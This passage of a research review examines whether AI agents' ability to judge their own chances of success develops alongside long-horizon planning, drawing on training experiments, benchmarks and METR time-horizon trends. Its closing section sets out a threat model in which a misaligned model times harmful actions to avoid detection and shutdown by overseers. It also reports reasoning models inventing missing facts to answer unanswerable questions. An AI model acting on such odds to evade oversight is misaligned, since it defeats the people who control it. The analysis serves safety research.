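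Johnson and Fowler worked out which degree of bias would spread through a population if the most successful individuals had the most offspring or imitators. In the simplest version, where everyone misjudges rivals by the same amount in one direction or the other, only overconfident populations are stable once the prize is worth more than one and a half times the harm from a fight. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold falls to about 0.7. Below it, underconfidence spreads, and an unbiased population is stable only exactly at the threshold. The more uncertain individuals are about their rivals, the larger the best bias becomes. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, found a similar advantage for overconfident states in a simulation of wars.

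The result depends heavily on the rule that an individual claims the prize only if it thinks it is stronger. In the example, an individual that knew it was weaker but could work out that its rival would stay away half the time would claim the prize and make the same average gain of 1, without any false belief. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their rule makes individuals act as if they had done a more demanding calculation of risk, and suggest that evolution may have favoured this shortcut. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, object that such explanations need to distinguish biased thinking, which can be optimal, from biased outcomes, which are not. An AI agent that can estimate the odds and the stakes needs the shortcut less.

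Other objections concern whether the model describes people. *Overconfidence is universal?* compares four populations and finds that overconfidence varies systematically with the subject, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives. It points out that Johnson and Fowler only speculated that, for most of human history, prizes were large enough relative to the harm from conflict. Jefferson argues that there is evidence against the broader theory that optimism evolved because its errors did little harm.

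Dawson and de Meza propose in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. People can then impress others with their confidence while their caution keeps them from taking the worst risks. Barkan and colleagues' contractors were similarly overconfident and cautious. If such an agent became better calibrated but stayed just as cautious, it could end up worse off, because it would start to decline jobs worth taking.

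In the model, overconfidence also helps only when a rival might back down. An agent bidding against others for a contract may have such a rival, but an agent fixing a software bug does not, and its confidence doesn't make the bug easier to fix. On tasks like this, overconfidence can help only by making the agent attempt more of them, which is worthwhile when failure has minor consequences. An agent that knew its real chances and the consequences of failure could attempt the same worthwhile tasks and skip the hopeless ones.

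## What happens to one ability when the other is trained

Developers can train an agent to judge its real chances of success, or they can train it on its tasks and hope that its self-assessment improves too. Developmental coupling predicts that training either self-assessment or planning will improve the other. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, mostly on small open-weight models. They usually measured how many tasks the models got right, which depends on more than planning.

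### Training self-assessment

An agent should find it easiest to judge its work just after seeing the result. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trained agents to do this while using databases to answer questions. The agent reads a question in English, writes a query in the database language SQL, and sees either the data it returns or an error message. The agent then states whether it thinks it has answered correctly. In the longer version of the task, it can revise its query over up to six turns.

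Zhu used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Normally the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus for accurate self-judgement:

reward = r + α·c

Here c is 1 if the agent's last judgement matches the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Zhu set α, the size of the bonus, to 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and then to 0. While the bonus applies, an agent that gives a wrong answer and judges it wrong receives 0.1 instead of 0.

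The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the longer version of the task, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Answers that were right | Self-judgements that were right | Share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 75.1% | 76.2% | 44.4% |
| RefGRPO | 76.5% | 77.8% | 7.7% |

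The large improvement in self-knowledge in the last column applies only to the answers that the agent flagged as wrong. Zhu's averages imply that the agent trained with the bonus flagged about 2 per cent of its answers, compared with about 7 per cent for the agent trained without it. The agent trained with the bonus therefore raised very few false alarms, but it also missed more of its mistakes. If it had called every answer right, its judgements would have been correct 76.5 per cent of the time, only 1.3 points below its actual rate.

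The judgements were more informative when a 3-billion-parameter model had one turn per question. After training with the bonus, it got 70.2 per cent of its answers and 79.7 per cent of its judgements right.

The bonus raised accuracy by 1.4 points in the 7B model and by 0.4 to 1.1 points in Zhu's three other comparisons. All four changes are in the direction that developmental coupling predicts, but they are small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain some of them.

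Larger or longer-lasting bonuses did not help more. When Zhu kept the bonus at 0.1 throughout training, the 3B model's accuracy on the longer task was 72.5 per cent, the same as without a bonus. A constant bonus of 0.2 improved its self-judgements further but reduced its accuracy to 71.5 per cent. On the single-turn task, even a constant bonus of 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly. Training for better self-judgement and training for better queries seem to compete once the bonus is large enough. If better self-judgement directly improved the model's queries, accuracy should have risen with the size of the bonus.

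Self-judgement helped more when Zhu used it as the reward in further training. Zhu continued training two partly trained 3B models without telling them which answers were right. The model that had trained with the bonus improved from 67.1 to 69.9 per cent. The other improved only from 68.3 to 68.8 per cent, because it soon approved nearly all of its answers and its rewards no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. An agent that can recognise its successes can therefore keep learning without being given the answers, at least for a while.

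### Learning to solve problems by judging solutions

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models on maths problems. They rewarded one version only for solving the problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

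| Model size | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Tokens per problem after training to solve | Tokens per problem after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and they used far fewer tokens. They were also better at recovering from mistakes that the researchers planted partway through a solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models could detect when their reasoning needed checking and so made fewer unnecessary checks.

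This is the most striking evidence that training self-assessment can improve performance, but the ordinary training it matched sometimes adds little. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smallest model's majority-vote score was 52.2 per cent before training, 54.2 per cent after training to solve and 55.2 per cent after training to judge. A model may also have to work through a maths problem to judge a solution, so practice at judging may partly be practice at solving. But an agent can't judge a forecast of its success on a two-day project by doing the project first. Chen and colleagues list planning among the areas where they have not tested their result.

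*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a model by rewarding it for predicting how hard a problem will be for it and how long its solution will be. The paper attributes gains in performance to these predictions.

### Better self-assessment without better results

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a probability that it was right. Their method, RLCR, combines the two in one reward:

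reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores -0.81 at 90 per cent confidence but only -0.01 at 10 per cent.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating no confidence in them. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model's average reward is highest when it states p as its confidence. That average is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it rises with the chance of being right. Without the first term, the average would be −p(1 − p), and an answer that was certainly wrong would get the same reward as one that was certainly right.

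A 7B model was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is ideal.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

RLCR greatly improved the model's self-assessment but left its accuracy about the same as ordinary training did. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model was 2.3 points more accurate than the ordinarily trained one, but when the researchers trained both on maths instead, it was 1.6 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions. The accurate confidence estimates also improved results when the model answered a question several times and the researchers weighted each answer by its confidence. As with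 the controller that Cao and colleagues built, this benefit came from an outside procedure that used the estimates.

### Training agents to foresee failure

These models judged single answers or finished queries. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7B agent to predict the result of a whole episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. With every action, the agent states the probability c that the episode will end in success. Training rewards it according to what eventually happens:

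reward for the prediction = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it has the same value for every step of the episode. An agent that states an 80 per cent chance of success at some step scores 0.96 for that prediction if the episode succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.

Hathidara first trained the agent offline, on recordings of earlier episodes. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (shopping tasks) and TextWorld (text adventure games). The table gives AUROC, calculated by comparing confidence at steps from successful episodes with confidence at steps from failed ones.

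| Environment | Before training | After training | Using only the step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The training raised discrimination, measured by AUROC, from about chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But on two of the three environments, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better. Successful episodes tend to end sooner, so a late step usually belongs to a failure, and an agent could score well just by losing confidence as time passed. When Hathidara statistically controlled for step number and output length, the trained agent's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had learned something else as well.

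Offline training can't show whether the agent completes more tasks, because the agent never acts on its own decisions. Hathidara therefore also trained it online, in ALFWorld, with several versions of the reward. Over the first three steps of an episode, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent's average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, much closer to the true rate. (Some of this is a general correction, and *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that such training teaches a model its overall level but little about its particular weaknesses.)

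Task success hardly changed. The untrained agent completed 20.1 per cent of its tasks, the trained versions completed between 18.9 and 20.3 per cent, and a control agent that earned no reward for accurate predictions completed 18.8 per cent. This is only weak evidence against developmental coupling. The training also rewarded the agent for completing tasks, and even that didn't improve its success, so the experiment can't show much about whether self-assessment would.

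On TextWorld, success rose from 14.6 to 26.2 per cent after training. The training also rewarded success directly, so better self-assessment may not have contributed to the improvement.

### Why tasks are easier to predict than attempts

In ALFWorld, Hathidara's agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The improvement was already visible at the first action, before the agent had seen its result. AUROC at that action rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Before training, when the agent always chose its most likely output, it gave every task the same 50 per cent chance of success at the first action.

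Hathidara compared successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task, over their first three steps. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and none of the changes was reliable.

Part of the explanation is timing. The agent immediately sees clues to how hard a task is in the instruction and starting scene. But every attempt at the task starts from the same instruction and scene, so nothing yet distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. The difference may depend on which cupboard the agent happens to open ten steps later.

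The training data also make it easier for the agent to learn to compare different tasks than to compare attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent makes six attempts to put a clean mug on a desk and all six fail. Training lowers its confidence at every step of all six, including the first. The agent learns that this kind of task usually goes badly, but learns nothing about what separates a good attempt from a bad one. It can learn that only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. Such groups were also rare in the ALFWorld test, where the untrained agent had mixed results on only 20 of 128 tasks. The test may therefore have missed a modest improvement.

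On TextWorld, the agent got better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps. However, the training also made it state its confidence in the required format more often, and Hathidara could not tell how much of the improvement came from this and how much from better foresight.

Training of this kind could help an agent choose five of ten repairs, because that choice requires comparing tasks. Deciding whether to abandon a repair halfway through requires the agent to recognise when the attempt is going badly, and the evidence that training helps with this is much weaker.

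### Training performance

If agents got better at self-assessment just by becoming more competent, they would not need separate training in it. Zhu's control agents provide a test because they earned rewards only for right answers. The table shows how this training changed the 3B model on the longer database task.

| | Before training | After training for right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 57.2% | 72.5% |
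| Self-judgements that were right | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right | 18.7% | 36.5% |

After training, the model judged its answers correctly more often, but mostly because more of its answers were right. Before training, its judgements were over 13 points more accurate than calling every answer right would have been. Afterwards, they were only about 3 points more accurate. The model also became much less likely to notice its mistakes. Zhu's figures imply that it flagged more than a third of its wrong answers before training and only about a fifth afterwards.

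The doubling in the last row overstates how much worse the model became at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When more of a model's answers are right, more of the answers it flags will be right too, even if it is no worse at telling them apart. If the model had kept flagging the same shares of its right and wrong answers, the share of flagged answers that were right would still have risen to about 30 per cent. In the 7B model, that share fell from 54.3 to 44.4 per cent.

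Zhu attributes the problem to *credit assignment*, which is how training determines which parts of an attempt deserve the reward. The agent gets a single reward for the whole attempt, so its final judgement shares the credit or blame for the query. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a question, two right and two wrong, and correctly judges one of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group average.

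| Attempt | Reward for right answers only | With a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, judged right | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Right answer, flagged as wrong | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer, flagged as wrong | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Wrong answer, judged right | −0.50 | −0.55 |

Training with the ordinary reward discourages the agent equally from admitting a mistake and from overlooking one. It also encourages doubt whenever the doubted answer turns out to be right.

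Even with the bonus, an admitted mistake scores below average in this group. The bonus has a clearer effect when all four attempts are wrong. Under the ordinary reward they all earn 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. With the bonus, the attempts that admit the mistake score above average. RefGRPO also divides these differences by the spread of rewards within the group, so a gap of 0.1 in an all-wrong group can have as much influence as a gap of 1 in a mixed group.

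Other control groups show a similar separation. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, rewarding only right answers raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell because its accuracy had moved closer to its high confidence. On unfamiliar questions, where its accuracy barely improved, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In Hathidara's offline WebShop tests, an agent trained without a reward for accurate predictions had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the untrained agent and between 0.82 and 0.88 for agents trained with one.

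Chen and colleagues found more mixed results when their models judged another model's maths solutions. Training to solve problems changed the accuracy of these judgements by 0.4, −4.6 and 4.4 percentage points in the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. Training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. In the 7B model, training to solve problems improved judgement almost as much as training to judge did, although judging another model's work may not require self-knowledge.

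### Reasoning training and the willingness to decline

Training for performance can also make a model less likely to abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer definitively, such as how much of a medicine to give a dog whose weight is not stated. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, where reasoning training normally helps most.

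The researchers also examined Tülu, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. The early stages, which taught the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, made it better at abstaining on most kinds of question. The last stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made it abstain less. Letting a reasoning model think for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell.

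The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the training may have weakened control more than monitoring. Instructions describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, which also suggests that the models could already recognise some of these questions.

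These results are only indirect evidence about whether models know their own abilities. Nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight, so a model doesn't need to know its own limits to see that it should decline. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how they train models for such questions. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that training a model to solve harder problems will also make it better at declining impossible ones.

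### Choosing what to practise

Self-assessment could also improve performance by helping an agent choose its own training. An agent learns little from goals it has already mastered or from goals it can't achieve at all. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built a system that directs practice towards goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. It estimates this change, called *learning progress*, as

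learning progress on a goal = |current chance of success − earlier chance of success|

Suppose the agent's estimated chance of growing a plant has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, while its estimated chance of picking up an object has stayed at 95 per cent and that of reaching an impossible goal has stayed at 0. Only growing a plant shows learning progress, so the agent practises that. If it later starts to forget how to pick up objects, its estimate for that goal will change too, and the agent will return to practising it.

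MAGELLAN makes these estimates with a copy of the agent's language model, which takes a description of a goal and predicts the chance of success. The copy learns from the results of recent attempts. Because it represents similar goals similarly, an attempt at one goal also updates the predictions for others like it. The agent picks its goals at random at first, then relies more on the estimates as training goes on.

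Gaven and colleagues tested the system in Little-Zoo, a small text world with 25,000 goals. Some goals involve only picking up an object, while others require a chain of steps, such as growing a plant, feeding it to a plant-eating animal, and then feeding that animal to a meat-eater. The hardest of these made up only 0.1 per cent of the goals, and 80 per cent of all goals were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed.

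A simpler way to estimate learning progress is to count successes. The researchers compared MAGELLAN with several ways of doing this:

- *Test every goal regularly.* This gives accurate estimates, but it requires so many extra attempts that the researchers judged it too costly to use here.
- *Count successes on each goal as the agent practises it.* This requires no extra attempts, but it ignores what practice on one goal teaches the agent about others.
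- *Count successes for groups of similar goals.* This is cheap and informative, but an expert has to sort the goals into groups first.

Each agent trained for 500,000 episodes, an average of only 20 for each of the 25,000 goals, so separate counts for each goal are based on very little data. Among the methods that did not rely on groups of goals defined by an expert, only MAGELLAN produced an agent that reached a success rate of 90 per cent on every type of goal. The agent that used separate counts never mastered the hardest type.

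The method that used the expert's groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. One group contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could quickly stop practising them. The method was also slightly better at predicting success on new goals, with an average error of 9 percentage points against MAGELLAN's 11. Counting successes separately for each goal gave an average error of 53 points, because it assumed a success rate of zero for untried goals. A simple record of successes can therefore work as well as learned self-assessment when somebody has already sorted the goals sensibly, but MAGELLAN learns the groups for itself.

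This is good evidence that estimates of an agent's abilities can speed up its learning, including on goals that take several steps. But the faster learning depends on a rule the designers wrote for choosing what to practise based on those estimates. The part of the system that predicts success is also separate from the part that acts, and the researchers found that training them separately was more stable. The acting part got better at its tasks without needing any information about its own abilities. The agent was also very small by current standards, with 248 million parameters, and the researchers warn against generalising from Little-Zoo to real settings.

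People can benefit from better self-assessment in a similar way. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (2003), Thiede, Anderson and Therriault had students read several texts, judge how well they understood each one and choose which to study again. Some students wrote keywords for each text after a delay, some did so straight after reading, and others wrote none. Those who wrote keywords after a delay judged their understanding more accurately than the others, chose better what to restudy, and did better on the tests overall. The students didn't need a rule for using their judgements, because a student who realises that a text is still unclear already has a reason to reread it.

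## Whether the two abilities will arrive together

In a training experiment, researchers can change either self-knowledge or planning in a small model and measure the effect on the other. But developers change the data, size and training methods all at once between generations of large models. The risk arguments depend on how the two abilities develop under these less controlled conditions.

### Four causal pictures

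The two abilities could be related in at least four ways:

- *Self-knowledge drives planning.* An agent that can judge its chances chooses better subgoals, so its planning improves when its self-knowledge does.
- *Practice at planning drives self-knowledge.* Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail, and training on them teaches it what it can do.
- *General ability drives both.* Larger models and better training improve each ability separately, much as they improve both translation and arithmetic.
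- *Substitutes fill the gap.* Tests, retries and time limits do the job that self-knowledge would otherwise do, so planning can improve without it.

| Causal picture | Expected across generations of models | Expected if somebody improves only one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge drives planning | Both rise, with self-knowledge first or at the same time | Better self-knowledge leads to better plans |
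| Practice at planning drives self-knowledge | Both rise, with planning first or at the same time | Training on long tasks leads to better self-knowledge |
| General ability drives both | Both rise, in either order | The other ability stays about the same |
| Substitutes fill the gap | Planning rises, but self-knowledge may not | The other ability stays about the same while the substitutes work |

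More than one picture can be true. Self-knowledge might drive planning when mistakes are irreversible, for example, while tests replace it in most coding.

Suppose a researcher measures both abilities in many models and finds that the better planners also know their own abilities better. This would count against the substitutes picture, but it would fit the other three equally well. An obvious remedy is to compare models of equal general ability, which a *partial correlation* does statistically. If P is planning, S is self-knowledge, G is general ability and r is the correlation between two of them, the partial correlation is:

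(r_PS − r_PG·r_SG) / √((1 − r_PG²)(1 − r_SG²))

If general ability correlates at 0.8 with both planning and self-knowledge, and nothing else links the two, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is 0, which correctly indicates no direct link. But researchers can only estimate general ability from benchmarks. If their estimate correlates at 0.9 with true ability, it will typically correlate at only 0.72 with planning and with self-knowledge. Controlling for the estimate then gives a partial correlation of 0.25, which wrongly suggests a direct link.

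Experiments that train only one ability are a better test of whether one drives the other. In small models, training self-assessment often left task performance about the same, and rewarding performance alone usually did little to help the models tell tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. We would expect larger effects if one ability strongly drove the other, though large models may differ.

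### Comparing weaker and stronger models

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks, then compared their forecasts on the same Python tasks. Forecasts improved with capability among Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend in either overconfidence or discrimination. The other experiments gave mixed results too. More capable models tended to learn more from their contract results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model.

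If general ability reliably improved self-knowledge, all three families should have improved. Some difference between companies also seems to matter, perhaps how they train a model after it has learned from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training tends to favour confident responses.

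*The Self-Execution Benchmark* tested whether 15 models could predict features of their own responses, and found no consistent gain with size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the weakest, averaged 58 per cent. Across all the models, though, self-prediction scores correlated with general ability at 0.59. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.85, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong.

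The average also combines three different tests. In one, the model says which words it would associate with a given word, and in another, whether it would answer a request or refuse. Only the third concerns its abilities. The model ranks four exam questions by how hard it will find them. Questions it gets wrong count as harder than those it gets right, and ties are broken by length, with longer answers counting as harder. Larger models put about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order and smaller models about 60 per cent. So size seemed to help on the test closest to capability self-knowledge, although smaller models also lost marks for answering in the wrong format.

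Reasoning didn't help with this ranking. Four reasoning models answered 88.2 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 80.1 per cent for four similar models without reasoning. But both groups ordered about the same share of the pairs correctly, 68.3 per cent for the reasoning models and 68.7 per cent for the others.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made a similar comparison by running the same ten models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but it did not consistently improve the models' plans for dividing a budget. It did help the models recognise unanswerable questions. On average, they left 47 per cent of these questions out of their plans with reasoning, up from 26 per cent without it.

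A model could get this result by leaving out more questions of every kind. The researchers therefore also calculated:

selectivity = share of unanswerable questions left out + share of answerable questions included − 1

A model that leaves out 40 per cent of each kind scores 0, because it isn't distinguishing between them. Selectivity was higher with reasoning in all ten models.

This result seems to conflict with the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that reasoning training makes models less likely to abstain, especially since the questions came from their benchmark. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training, whereas Al Nazi and Roy Dipta switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also had their models choose from a list of questions before answering any. It may be easier for a model to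 leave a question out of a plan than to decline it after starting to answer it.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models and concluded that scale does not solve the problem. One measure was how often a model went ahead with a task in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. In the Llama 3.1 family, this rate was 79 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 55 per cent for the 70-billion and 61 per cent for the 405-billion.

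Wang then gave the models information about their own strengths and weaknesses. Across the 16 models, the average failure rate was:

| What the model received | Failure rate in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and instructions for using them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that used the scores to decide for it | 14.3% |

The scores alone made no difference, which counts against the idea that better self-knowledge automatically improves an agent's choices. Most of the outside program's large apparent advantage comes from how Wang counted failures, because the model could no longer fail at a task once the program handed it to somebody else. Assuming that whoever received these tasks got half of them right, overall success rose from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent, a much smaller gain. The figures also need some caution because the paper's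 text gives 94 per cent as the highest failure rate of any model without help, while its table lists one at 100 per cent.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cite three other studies that do find improvement with scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, and Xiong and colleagues found that both calibration and failure prediction improved. Guoxin Wang and colleagues found that stronger models were better at assessing themselves, even when the researchers separated self-assessment from the ability to do the task.

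### Why the results disagree

Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), smaller models are overconfident on tasks of every kind, while larger ones are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks. This pattern can appear even if self-knowledge never improves. If every model gave itself a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, a model that succeeded half the time would be overconfident by 40 points, and a stronger one that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would be overconfident by only 10. If harder tasks then lowered the stronger model's success rate to 50 per cent, it too would be overconfident by 40 points. Users usually give better agents harder work, so improved calibration on a fixed benchmark may not last in practice.

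It also helps to separate what a forecast requires. To combine scores from ordinary benchmarks, *The Self-Execution Benchmark* used a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of success = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. An agent needs to estimate both to forecast its success. Broad knowledge of the world should help it estimate difficulty, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* suggests that models' forecasts consist largely of difficulty estimates.

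Ability, by contrast, changes with each generation, and a new model may judge itself by what it has read about its predecessors, as Variengien suggests. If a task has a difficulty of 1 and ability rises from 0 in the old model to 2 in the new one, the chance of success rises from 27 to 73 per cent. A new model that still assumes the old ability will forecast 27 per cent. It will rank tasks as well as before but turn down work that it could do. On this account, general ability should improve discrimination more reliably than calibration. The results of the ranking test in the Self-Execution Benchmark fit this account, but those for the GPT and Llama families in Barkan and colleagues' experiment don't.

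Stated confidence may also be a poor measure of what models have learned about their own ability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves in several ways. Larger models rated their ability higher and the effort a task would take lower, while confidence varied less with model size. These differences shrank on hard tasks. They are also only differences in how high or low the ratings were, so they don't show that larger models rate themselves more accurately.

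Evidence on the newest models is limited. Barkan and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Tests of 2026 models have each measured something different, and some found overconfidence while others found underconfidence. Overconfidence may be fading in the newest models, but only running the same test on several generations could establish that.

### Growth in the length of tasks

The length of tasks that agents can complete shows a much clearer trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for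 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

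The rate of growth is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if METR's timings of human work were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

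Equal multiples of time also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and all the recent growth has been in the harder range.

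If long tasks depended heavily on accurate forecasts, such rapid growth should have come with an obvious improvement in forecasting. Comparisons of models show only uneven improvement, at least up to late 2025. This best fits the view that the two abilities are substitutes, though general ability could also have improved both at very different rates.

However, a time horizon does not directly measure planning. An agent might finish a week's work by choosing one sensible step after another, with little planning in advance. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent has to notice a mistake before it can adapt to it, so agents may have become better at monitoring their work in progress even if their forecasts did not improve. In software, though, a failing test often reveals the mistake to the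 agent.

Progress has been slower where such checks are missing. METR's update includes tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

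Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark and has fewer automatic checks. If substitutes account for much of the recent growth, self-knowledge may matter more as agents move into this kind of work.

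### Consequences for timing and risk

If self-knowledge and planning were closely linked, developers would rarely see one without the other. A model with both could appear within one or two model generations, leaving little time to study either ability alone. If the link were weak, researchers would have more time to study how a long-horizon planner behaves while it still misjudges its chances of success. They could also train a weak planner to forecast well and check whether it reports its forecasts honestly.

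The extra time might still be short. At the current rate, agents' tasks would become three times as long during a six-month delay between the two abilities. Loose coupling also doesn't determine which ability comes first, and so far planning appears to be ahead.

A loose link between the two abilities also gives little reassurance about Cotra's and Carlsmith's arguments, which depend mainly on other parts of situational awareness. If AI agents are slow to learn what they can do, that is only weak evidence that those other parts are developing slowly too.

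Barkan and colleagues argue that poor capability self-knowledge currently reduces the risk from misaligned models in several scenarios where a model has a lot to lose by failing. Suppose a model has ten opportunities to take a harmful action but would succeed at only two, and its overseers would notice a failure and shut it down. If it can't tell which two, its first attempt has an 80 per cent chance of failing. A model that knows these odds has a reason to act only if success is worth more than four times what it would lose by failing. With perfect self-knowledge, it would act only on the two opportunities where it would succeed.

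This protection depends on overseers noticing failures and responding to them. It is also weaker against an overconfident model, because such a model will make more attempts, and even a failed attempt can do damage. Overconfidence also makes accidents more likely. An agent with no harmful aims may delete a customer's records because it wrongly believes it can move them safely to a new system.

Barkan and colleagues also warn that calibration could improve rapidly. Some of their contractors became more selective after only a few results, and Damani and colleagues removed most of a small model's calibration error through training. Wherever developers can check whether a task succeeded, they can also score the model's forecast, so training data is easy to produce. Developers also have a commercial reason to improve calibration, because customers would prefer an agent that knows when it can't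 do a job.

Discrimination will probably improve more slowly. Forecasts that are accurate on ordinary work may not be as accurate for rare or unfamiliar actions, or for combinations of familiar skills. On tasks that combined two subjects, every model Wang tested had an average confidence above 73 per cent, but none got more than 54 per cent right. A harmful plan with many steps could involve both unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar combinations of skills.

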